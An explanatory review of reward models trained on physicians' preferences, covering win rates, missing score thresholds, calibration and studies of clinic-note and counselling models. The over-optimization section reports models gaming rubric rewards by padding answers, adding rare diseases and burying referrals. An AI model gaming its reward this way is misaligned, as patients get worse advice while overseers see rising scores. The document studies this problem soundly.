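# Whether clinicians accept the outputs of reward models trained on physician preferences for use with patients

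## What a physician-preference reward model is, and what accepting its output means

A physician-preference reward model is a program that gives medical answers a numerical score. Developers train it on records of doctors choosing between two answers to the same question, and it learns to score answers like the ones doctors picked more highly. Developers then use the scores to train a separate language model that writes answers for patients or drafts replies for their doctors, or to filter that model's answers. They commonly report the result as a win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges prefer the new model's answer.

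Even when the win rate is high, someone still has to decide whether an answer may reach a patient, either unchanged or after editing. That decision is an acceptability verdict. The verdicts of senior clinicians (attendings, consultants and their equivalents, who practise independently) matter most, because these clinicians are responsible for care that junior staff and software help to deliver. How well preferences can predict these verdicts depends on what the training data contains and who provided it.

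### From one choice to a trained model

In an invented example, a woman who started the blood-pressure drug amlodipine two weeks ago writes to her clinic that her ankles have swollen and asks whether to stop taking the tablets. A language model produces two answers. Answer A explains that swelling is a common side effect, asks whether she is short of breath, and tells her to keep taking the tablets until the clinic calls later that day. Answer B tells her more warmly that the swelling is harmless and will pass. A physician reads both and picks A. The question, the two answers and the physician's choice make up a preference pair.

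Developers gather thousands of such pairs and fit the reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model whose final stage has been changed to output a single number instead of text. For *Zhongjing* (2023), a Chinese medical model, the developers added a single layer to their base model and trained the resulting reward model on 20,000 sentences ranked by six annotators, with a medical expert settling disagreements. Training generally uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, training adjusts it until the order reverses or the gap narrows. It can then score answers that no physician has seen.

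Finally, developers use the reward model to train the policy model, the language model that writes the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two uses for the reward model here, as a target for further training and as a filter for data. In filtering, often called rejection sampling, the policy model writes several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep the best for another round of training. In *UltraMedical* (2024), a biomedical project, the reward model also labels new answers from the policy model, which produces more preference pairs without further human choices.

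Clinicians review text from the policy model, which the reward model has helped to select or shape. They do not review the reward model's own output, which is a number and cannot itself be safe or unsafe for a patient. If they reject the text, the physicians' original choices may have been poor, the reward model may have generalised badly from good choices, or the policy model may lack the medical knowledge. The developer cannot tell which of these happened from the rejection alone.

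### Three ways to train the policy model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer supplies questions with example answers, and training makes the policy model more likely to produce similar ones. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, describe it as training a model to mimic. Answer B would not be used, because the model would be trained only on a good reply.

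Reinforcement learning against a reward brings in the reward model. The policy model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, a project on protecting patient records during training, states the objective in its usual form:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

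Here $x$ is the patient's question, $y$ the answer, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score and $\pi_\theta$ the policy model. The KL term measures how far the policy model has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a copy of it from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy model could produce odd text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy model on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, used it to build LLaMA-Clinic, which writes clinic notes from recorded consultations. For one pair, with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, their loss is equivalent to

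$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{0}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{0}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before DPO and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the starting model and the rejected answer loses it. LLaMA-Clinic thus carries physicians' preferences without containing a reward model in the strict sense, and much of what people call preference training in medicine is of this type.

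Training on rejected answers can improve a model beyond what good answers alone achieve. On open-ended questions from medical licensing exams, Savage and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised one small model's accuracy from 7% to 28%, and adding DPO raised it to 36%. DPO gave no further improvement on a task with a clear-cut rule, spotting urinary infections in short passages. Developers might also want bad examples to discourage a specific error. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a 2025 review by Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, describes a team that used DPO to stop a report-writing model from inventing comparisons with earlier scans.

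### Whose judgement the training signal contains

The phrase "physician preference" covers at least four different things, and papers do not always make plain which one they mean.

The simplest preference label is a physician's own choice. For LLaMA-Clinic, three licensed internal medicine physicians read three drafts of each note and picked the best and the worst, judging clinical readiness, correctness and format. Wang and colleagues also told them to make small corrections to the draft they favoured, such as fixing a factual error, so the "chosen" text was partly written by the physicians. Labelling took longer than any other step in building the model, which partly explains why other developers look for substitutes.

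One substitute is to have an AI system choose the preferred output and people check the choice. An earlier stage of the same project treated the note from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as preferred and LLaMA-Clinic's note as rejected in every pair. The team reviewed outputs by hand in each round to confirm that this assumption held. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (2023) used a language model such as ChatGPT to score the candidate answers, with real doctors' diagnoses as a reference for factual accuracy. In both cases the ranking comes from the AI, although doctors constrain it.

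Physicians can also approve the criteria used to score answers. In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system drafted a rubric (a list of criteria for marking an answer) for each question, and medical professionals corrected samples in batches of 500. A second AI system then applied the criteria, and its judgments matched those of human experts 93.2% of the time.

Preference data can also be built from text physicians have already written. Bhujel used doctors' replies from a public collection of medical dialogues as the chosen answers. For the rejected ones, he prompted a general language model to respond as a non-expert and avoid detailed differential diagnosis (weighing the possible causes). No clinician compared the answers. The paper's pseudocode instead describes a language model scoring the candidates and picking the pair, so the exact source of the signal is uncertain.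 A reward model trained on such pairs may do well just by distinguishing specific text from generic text. *ChiMed-GPT* (2023), another Chinese medical model, shows the risk. Its first reward model reached 98% accuracy within about 200 training steps because the accepted and rejected answers were so easy to tell apart, and the developers added further answers to make the task harder.

An advantage of using doctors' past messages is that a doctor judged each one fit to send to a patient. But that judgement was one doctor's, made with one patient's history to hand and often in a hurry. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, fine-tuned models on 144,000 real exchanges from a hospital's messaging portal. For testing, they also paid clinicians to write replies without the usual pressure on time and staff, reasoning that what a clinician sends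 on a working day may differ from what the same clinician would consider ideal.

The source of the preferences can differ even within one study. Savage and colleagues, most of them physicians, used a doctor's decisions as the preferred answers for sorting patient messages by urgency. For summarising hospital notes, they used GPT-4's text as the preferred answer and a weaker model's text as the rejected one. They used both sets as preference data for DPO, but only the message-sorting set recorded a physician's judgement.

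### Better, good, or fit to send

A physician who picks answer A over answer B has judged A to be better, but she may not think A is good. Suppose the chart of the woman on amlodipine lists heart failure, so her swollen ankles could be a sign that it is getting worse. A doctor who had read the chart might send neither answer. The comparison would still produce a preference pair with A as the preferred answer, because a forced choice doesn't let the doctor choose "neither".

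Measuring how good an answer is requires a grade. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected both grades and choices from the same people. On MOOVE, their online platform, clinicians pick the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and they also score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria that include harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score marks content as clinically unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable, and the failure rate is the share of ratings at −1 or below. These scores come close to a judgment of whether an answer is acceptable, but clinicians give them with no particular patient waiting for the reply, and a score of 0 or +1 does not mean that anyone agreed to send the answer.

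The decision to send a text depends on more than the text itself, especially on who will read it next. When other physicians rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes for "real-world readiness", the instructions asked them to imagine proofreading and editing each note before filing it. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small factual errors if a note needs less editing. That makes sense for a physician who will correct the note, but much less for a patient reading it alone. Text can also be rated highly and still not be considered ready to send without review. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages. They rated replies from two hospital-managed systems higher in quality than drafts from Epic, the electronic-records vendor, and expected them to need less editing. The study still concludes that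 a human must review every reply before it is sent.

No study appears to have trained a model on physicians' choices, asked independent senior clinicians to accept or reject each answer for use with patients, and checked those verdicts against the reward scores. Bhujel trained a reward model on preference pairs and used it to train a policy model, but judged the result with automatic metrics and rule-of-thumb safety checks. Wang and colleagues had physicians choose between drafts and different physicians rate the finished notes, but the notes were for medical records, and DPO produced no separate reward scores to compare with the ratings. Elhassan and colleagues can compare votes with safety grades for existing models, but they did not train on the votes. Any claim that reward scores predict acceptance therefore has to combine partial evidence from separate studies.

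### A draft for a clinician, or a reply to the patient

Patient-facing use takes two forms, and the same answer can be acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other. In clinician-checked use, the model drafts a reply and a clinician edits, sends or discards it. According to Seegmiller and colleagues, this can go wrong if the clinician spends so long fixing the draft that it saves no time, or if a bad passage reaches the patient unnoticed. They estimate the editing needed by comparing a draft with a clinician's own reply and counting what the clinician would have to add and delete.

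An accurate draft may still need editing before it is ready to use. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) gave nine ophthalmologists 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others directly, and told the system how to change the rest. The drafts were mostly accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and local patients' expectations. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. The study also found automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, so a clinician's approval is weaker evidence of a draft's quality than it looks.

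Hospital records raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses 146,681 records from Stanford Health Care, each containing a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's final reply. When the reply repeats the draft, the clinician may have approved every word or only skimmed it, and the text is the same in both cases.

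In direct use, no clinician checks the reply before the patient reads it, so nobody can add the missing question about breathlessness or accept or reject answers one at a time. A reviewer has to decide from a sample of answers whether to approve the system for questions patients haven't asked yet. That approval also covers precautions such as those Bhujel recommends, which include passing high-risk questions to a human and keeping logs for audit.

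Many people already get health information from AI tools, mostly outside any clinic's control. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of American adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In an earlier KFF poll, reported in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health did not follow up with a health professional.

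## What a preference score can and cannot say about acceptability

### A scale with no zero

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r_A - r_B)\big)}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73%. If A scores −4 and B scores −5, the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 73%. Physicians' choices fit both sets of scores equally well. A developer could add 100 to every score without changing a single prediction, so no particular score marks the line above which an answer is acceptable. The 73% is also only a forecast of which answer a judge will pick. It is not the probability that the answer is correct or safe.

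The level of a reward model's scores can even shift from one question to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, shows that the model's fit to the preference data depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same question. A reply about swollen ankles and a reply about chest pain can therefore both score 3 without being equally good. A reward model may score replies to different questions consistently, but its training does not require it to.

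Statisticians often fix the level of preference scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. Zero is then the average for the answers compared, so the better answers in a uniformly dangerous set would still have positive scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that safety gating, where a system releases an answer only if it passes a check, needs an additional step to convert scores into probabilities. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering if comparisons are the only evidence. That seems too pessimistic for medicine, because physicians make absolute decisions whenever they send or withhold a reply, and developers could collect those decisions too.

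### How a high win rate can hide unsafe answers

A model can win most comparisons and still give more unsafe answers. Suppose physicians compare models X and Y on 100 questions and prefer X on 80, but X gives five unsafe answers and Y gives one. Even if the physicians voted against all five of X's unsafe answers, those would account for only five of its 20 losses. A win rate gives a vote for a slightly clearer explanation the same weight as a vote against a dangerous dose. At the same rates, X would produce 500 unsafe replies to 10,000 patient messages and Y would produce 100.

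A study of a hundred questions can also be large enough to show which model doctors prefer but far too small to show which is safer. If doctors liked two models equally, an 80–20 split would almost never occur by chance. But if X and Y were equally unsafe and gave six unsafe answers between them, those answers would still split at least as unevenly as five to one about a fifth of the time.

In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where clinicians ask their own questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences across 12 models. They gave reasons for only 153 of these preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. Clinicians can answer "neither", but the site's Bradley–Terry ranking places models only relative to each other. A hospital therefore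 cannot tell from the top model's rating of 1110 how many of that model's answers a clinician would send to patients. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians' votes poorly predicted their safety grades.

### Strengths that offset a dangerous error

A reviewer who finds a dangerous dose in a reply will reject it, however clear the rest is. But a single total score can rank that reply above a safer one. If it gets 9 out of 10 for clarity, 9 for completeness and 2 for safety, it totals 20, while a reply that gets 6, 6 and 7 totals 19.

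Scoring each quality separately does not solve this if the developer then adds the scores up. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, trained a medical reward model to score each dimension on its own, but summed the scores into one reward for training the policy model. A reward model trained on overall choices has no separate dimensions and learns whatever mixture of qualities best predicts the physicians' choices. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley–Terry scores can include a consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers, so an answer with weaker substance scores higher whenever its advantage in style outweighs that weakness.

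Geng and colleagues designed ProMedical so that no other quality can outweigh a safety violation. They compare two answers first on the number of safety violations, and consider clinical proficiency only if those are equal. Qualities such as empathy come last. Training requires a single score, so they make the penalty for one violation at least as large as the most an answer can score on everything else. This works only if the reward model detects the violation. On their own benchmark, their best version detected 86.8% of violations, and 91.5% of the violations it flagged were real.

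### What happens when a model trains against the score

A reward model predicts its judges' preferences imperfectly, so it will overrate some answers. Training the policy model to score highly tends to produce more of those answers. This can lead to over-optimization, in which the reward score keeps rising while the quality developers want stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed this in a synthetic setting, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

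This problem comes from errors that favour a particular kind of answer, such as a long one, because training can then steer the model towards that kind of answer. The missing zero point doesn't cause it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if every score were too high by the same amount, the ranking would stay correct and picking the top answer would do no harm.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a severe medical case in which training raised a model's score but made its answers worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a rubric reward, the weighted sum of an AI judge's marks on each criterion. They tested the result on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with criteria for marking the replies. Training raised the score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but lowered it from 54.1 to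 26.0 on held-out physician-written criteria, which test whether the reply gets the main decision right. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so a model could increase its reward by doing both. Answers that were 42% shorter were no more appropriate. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together, so that easy points could no longer make up for a missed critical criterion, raised the held-out score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Plain supervised fine-tuning on example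 answers from the same collection reached 66.3.

The quality of the judge also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined criteria that a medical model newly satisfied during training, according to the AI judge that set its reward. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but AI judges that saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers overall. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes more specifically clinical exploits. Models added rare diseases to every case to earn points, or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases, and the developers had to add a penalty for both.

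These medical studies cover the link between a reward and the answers it produces. AI systems graded the answers, so the results cannot show what senior clinicians would decide, and the rewards did not come from physicians' pairwise choices. For rewards learned from pairs, the best recent evidence is not medical. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly in proportion to

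$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further training brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. Extra data helps slowly. On this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the ceiling by only about 15%, for ten times the physicians' work.

The usual remedies for over-optimization also have limits. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but the gains shrink with each round. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that DPO does not avoid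 the problem either.

### Turning a score into a verdict

Over-optimization can happen without any training, when a developer uses the score to pick the best of several drafts. If every draft is bad, this method selects the least bad one. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) tested it on generated film reviews and found that the number of unacceptable outputs it selected more than doubled as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 32.

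Their solution was to let judges reject all the options. The score for answer $y$ to question $x$ then becomes

$$R(x,y) = \log P(\text{choose } y) - \log P(\text{reject all})$$

and the scale has a zero, where a judge is as likely to pick the answer as to reject everything. Using this score as a guardrail cut the number of unacceptable outputs by 70%. For patients, though, even odds would be a poor standard. If a clinic sees one draft at a time and wants a 95% chance that a reviewer would accept it, the score has to be about 2.9.

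Developers who already have an ordinary reward model can measure afterwards how its scores relate to acceptability. They take a random sample of drafts written for real patient questions and ask senior clinicians to accept or reject each one without seeing its score. Then they calculate the share accepted in each score range. The resulting calibration curve might show that clinicians accept 70% of drafts scoring around 1 and 99% of those scoring around 4. Because score levels can shift between questions, cardiology and dermatology may need separate curves. The developers also need a new curve after each round of training against the reward, since training changes which answers get high scores.

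The clinic still has to choose how likely acceptance must be before it releases a draft. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule for a decision with two kinds of error. Applied here, the threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{c_{\text{bad}}}{c_{\text{bad}} + c_{\text{good}}}$$

where $c_{\text{bad}}$ is the cost of releasing an unacceptable draft and $c_{\text{good}}$ the cost of holding back an acceptable one. If releasing a bad draft is 99 times as costly, the clinic should release only drafts with at least a 99% chance of being acceptable. Gans argues for learning the probabilities first and applying the costs later, because costs differ between users and change over time. He makes an exception for cases where people find the probabilities too hard to use, when building the costs into the model may work better.

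A threshold can remove most bad drafts and still let some through. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are unacceptable, and the threshold catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. It would then miss 10 unacceptable drafts and flag 95 good ones.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 855 | 10 | 865 |
| Held back | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

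The share of bad drafts falls from 5% before filtering to about 1.2% among those released. Filtering could help substantially if a clinician also checks the released drafts. If the drafts go straight to patients, ten people receive a reply that a reviewer would have rejected. A stricter threshold would catch more of the ten, but staff would then have to handle more than 95 good drafts held back by mistake.

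### How many reviews it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose reviewers check $n$ released drafts and find nothing unacceptable. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p$ is approximately $3/n$, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three.

If 100 reviews find no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be up to 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews without a failure, or 100 hours of a physician's time at two minutes per review. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the clinic would then need roughly 4,700 reviews to reach 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the drafts are a random sample from the intended use and that reviewers notice every failure. If reviewers miss one failure in five, the clinic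 needs 3,750 reviews with no recorded failures to reach the same limit. Preference pairs can't provide such a limit, however many a developer collects, because they don't record whether physicians found each draft acceptable.

### Why developers still collect preferences

Preferences are usually quicker to collect than careful grades, because a physician can often tell which of two replies is better before she can say what grade either deserves. Comparisons also cancel out differences in strictness between physicians. A lenient physician and a strict one may agree that reply A is better than reply B, even if the strict one would send neither. This makes the data more consistent but removes the information needed to judge whether a reply is acceptable.

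Preference scores omit whether each answer is acceptable, but this matters much less when all of them are. If two replies about swollen ankles are both accurate and safe, a physician's choice of the clearer one is sensible training data. Some evidence suggests that such choices reflect more than presentation. Wu and colleagues' ranking correlated at 0.96 with a version adjusted for length, formatting and citations, although bold text and lists did influence votes.

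Developers can collect both preferences and judgments of acceptability from the same reading. After a physician chooses between two answers, they can ask whether she would send each one to a patient. She has already read both, so this takes little extra effort, and it gives the developers accept-or-reject labels to compare with the reward scores.

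## Models trained on clinicians' preferences, and how clinicians rated them

Four projects come close to testing whether clinicians accept what preference-trained models write. In all four, clinicians scored or compared answers, but nobody asked them whether they would send one to a patient.

Only LLaMA-Clinic, the note-writing model from Wang and colleagues, learned from physicians' own choices. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) trained counselling models on PsyCoPref, a set of preference pairs that GPT-4o labelled. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model called ClinRM to train psychiatry models with a method called ClinMPO. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test of existing reward models on counselling replies.

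| Project | Source of the preferences or reward | Clinicians who judged | What they gave | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Clinic, Wang and colleagues | Three internists | Three other physicians | Scores from 1 to 5 | Clinicians using the medical record |
| PsyCoPref, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Two therapists, who also checked the labels | Choices, and scores from 1 to 5 | Clients, after a therapist's review |
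| PRMB, Zhou and colleagues | Counsellors' replies paired with deliberately flawed ones | Three therapy practitioners | Choices | Counselling clients, some of them simulated |
| ClinMPO, Lin and colleagues | A rubric by five psychiatry experts, with examples by GPT-5 | Three clinicians | Scores on each criterion | None (answers to exam questions) |

With only two or three reviewers each, none of these projects can show whether senior clinicians judge more strictly than junior ones.

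### Clinic notes trained on internists' choices

LLaMA-Clinic dates from 2024 and builds on Llama 2, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Its design is still unusual because the physicians who rated the finished notes were different from those whose choices trained the model.

Three internists compared draft notes for 147 scripted conversations between doctors and patients. Wang and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the work took so long. They told the internists to pick the note that would be most helpful to them as clinicians, and to ignore medical errors as long as the note matched the conversation. This suits a note, which should record what the doctor said. But if the doctor in the recording told the woman on amlodipine that swollen ankles are always harmless, a note repeating this would count as correct, while a message telling her the same could hurt her.

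Three other physicians, two in internal medicine and one in family medicine, then rated notes for 40 further conversations. All were co-authors of the paper, which describes them as having rich experience of outpatient practice but gives no years. They rated two sections of each note separately, the patient's account and the doctor's assessment and plan. For each section they saw three versions in random order, without knowing who wrote them. LLaMA-Clinic wrote one and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro another. The third came from the internists who had supplied the preferences. The raters scored each version from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

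| Score | Accuracy | Completeness | Readiness for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very poor | Much false or invented content | Much important information missing | Unusable, or needs significant edits |
| 3, acceptable | Some minor false or invented content | A minor piece of information missing | Needs some edits |
| 5, very good | No incorrect or misleading statements | All important information present | Needs no edits |

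### What "acceptable" meant

In 90.4% of individual evaluations, clinicians rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable or better on all three criteria. In about one in ten, the notes fell short of a standard that already allowed minor invented content. Allowing such content is reasonable for a draft that a physician will correct, but not for a message to a patient.

The readiness score was also partly relative. Raters saw three versions side by side and were asked, "which note would you prefer the most?", so they could give a note a high score simply because the other two were worse.

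LLaMA-Clinic's average readiness score for the assessment and plan was 0.1 points higher than the physicians'. The averages are 4.2 and 4.1 in the abstract, but 4.1 and 4.0 in the results section. Wang and colleagues chose not to test for statistical significance because they had so few raters, and a gap this small shows at most that the notes were of similar quality. Gemini's notes scored highest on all three criteria. The raters agreed well with each other, at 0.80 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though the measure counts close ratings as partial agreement.

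One of the three raters also assessed possible harm. He reread every note section he had marked below 5 for accuracy or completeness, which was 22 of Gemini's, 31 of LLaMA-Clinic's and 39 of the physicians'. He judged that one Gemini section could cause harm, mild to moderate in extent, and that none of the LLaMA-Clinic or physician sections would. Gemini had the best average scores, and a single case proves little about it. The LLaMA-Clinic result is also limited evidence, because it depends on one rater's judgement and each system wrote only 80 sections. By the rule of three, finding no harmful sections among 80 is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%.

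The rater found flaws in about half of the 39 sections written by his physician colleagues, so a rule that accepted only flawless text from a model would also reject about half of the physicians' own writing.

### How much the physicians' choices contributed

The ratings cannot isolate the effect of training on the internists' preferences, because the blinded raters saw only the final version of LLaMA-Clinic. Before this training, the model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and three rounds of DPO on Gemini's notes. The raters would also have had to rate the version from just before the training on internists' preferences.

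The paper reports that invented or inaccurate information was the most common problem in the first drafts the physicians reviewed. After one round of training on their choices, two of the three reviewers noticed fewer such errors. These informal impressions are encouraging, but people who have spent hours correcting a model may expect to see improvement.

Wang and colleagues also published a log of what went wrong, which shows that a model can learn to rank preference pairs correctly and still write poor notes. In early rounds with Gemini's notes, the models learned to rank the preferred note above the rejected one in every training pair, often within half a pass through the data. Some of them then got much worse at writing notes. Between two rounds, one small model's overlap with the reference assessments and plans dropped from 0.49 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model wrote the wrong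 section of the note and frequently returned nothing. Lowering the learning rate fixed most of these problems.

Automatic scores weren't a reliable substitute for reading the notes either. A physician on the team read notes from several high-scoring models, and the model whose notes sounded most like a real doctor's did not have the highest overlap score.

### Counselling replies with GPT-4o's preferences

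PsyCoPref is closer to patient-facing use, because its texts are replies to people in distress. Zhang and colleagues collected 26,483 messages describing problems such as anxiety, family conflict and loneliness. For each message, four language models from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles that the team had developed with experts in social work and psychiatry. The principles include empathy, avoiding harmful content, and supporting the client's confidence in making decisions. Two replies became a training pair if their average scores differed by at least one point.

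To check the labels, the team hired two professional therapists through the freelancing site Upwork and showed them 200 pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174. One matched GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. If neither therapist could declare a tie, both must have preferred GPT-4o's rejected reply in 10 pairs. The agreement with GPT-4o is respectable for synthetic labels, but the check covered only pairs that GPT-4o had scored far apart, and therapists would probably agree less about replies of similar quality.

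The reward models trained on these pairs reached 98.1% and 97.8% accuracy on test pairs. The test pairs were easy because each contrasted the best-scoring and worst-scoring replies to a message, with scores at least one point apart. More importantly, the accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4o, so raising it further would only make the models match GPT-4o more closely. If therapists matched GPT-4o's labels on the test pairs as often as they did in the check, a reward model that reproduces 98% of the labels would agree with a therapist about 87% to 90% of the time.

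The team used the reward models to train policy models. In each round, the policy model wrote eight replies to a message, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy model on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. The best model, PsyCo-Llama3-8B, won 87% of comparisons with GPT-4o, up from 29% before training. GPT-4o was the opponent, the judge and the source of the original labels, so this figure alone is weak evidence of what therapists would prefer. When the models had to write replies about as long as GPT-4o's, the win rate fell to 77%, which suggests that some of the advantage came from length.

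The two therapists compared PsyCo-Llama3-8B with GPT-4o on 200 pairs of replies, with the order varied so that it would not reveal the source. They clearly preferred PsyCo-Llama3-8B overall, and GPT-4o's judgements matched theirs in 82.5% of cases. When replies had no length limit, the therapists found PsyCo-Llama3-8B's less clear than GPT-4o's. The therapists had also checked the labels, so an independent panel might have rated PsyCo-Llama3-8B less favourably.

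### A better reply that a clinician might still reject

Zhang and colleagues also asked the therapists for absolute scores. On 100 randomly chosen replies, PsyCo-Llama3-8B averaged above 4 out of 5 on every principle except clarity, which fell below 4 in one of the two length settings. These averages are good, but they could include a few harmful replies. If 95 replies scored 5 for avoiding harm and five scored 1, the average would still be 4.8.

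An example that the paper presents as a typical success shows the problem. A client writes that they have become increasingly paranoid over the winter and suspect it is more than anxiety. The client feared that relatives would kill them, had panic attacks over a water fountain they thought was poisoned, and refused to eat an ice cream because its wrapper looked suspicious. PsyCo-Llama3-8B's reply acknowledges their distress at length, asks about the other symptoms, and offers to look for triggers and work on ways to manage the fear. GPT-4o's reply covers similar ground with less warmth. The paper presents PsyCo-Llama3-8B's reply as better because it is more detailed and creates a stronger emotional connection.

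The choice is reasonable on those grounds. But fears of poisoning and of being killed by relatives can be signs of psychosis, and neither reply asks whether the client is safe or suggests a prompt psychiatric assessment. A psychiatrist might accept either reply as the opening of a live session, where they can follow up within seconds, but could well refuse to send either one as a written answer to someone at home.

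Zhang and colleagues describe the replies as suggestions to help therapists draft a response, and write that clients should not see a reply until a real therapist has reviewed it.

### Telling a sound reply from a flawed one

PRMB tests reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Zhou and colleagues took 118 counselling cases of six sessions each from textbooks, the American Psychological Association's website and a synthetic dataset. The counsellor's original reply at each point is the preferred answer. Language models wrote the rejected answers, deliberately adding a subtle flaw to each. The flaws come from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as finding the therapist faintly judgemental or coming away with less hope.

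Three licensed CBT practitioners chose between the two replies in 200 pairs. Individually, they picked the counsellor's original in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs, and a majority of them picked it in 96%. Practitioners can therefore usually spot the flaw when they see both replies together. But clinicians normally read a single drafted reply, and these results don't show that they would notice the flaw in one or approve the original on its own.

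Reward models did worse on the task. The top-ranked one chose the original in 86.5% of pairs. On a separate set of questions, it scored the original above all four flawed replies 67.0% of the time. A developer who used it to choose among one sound draft and four deliberately flawed ones would get a flawed one about a third of the time.

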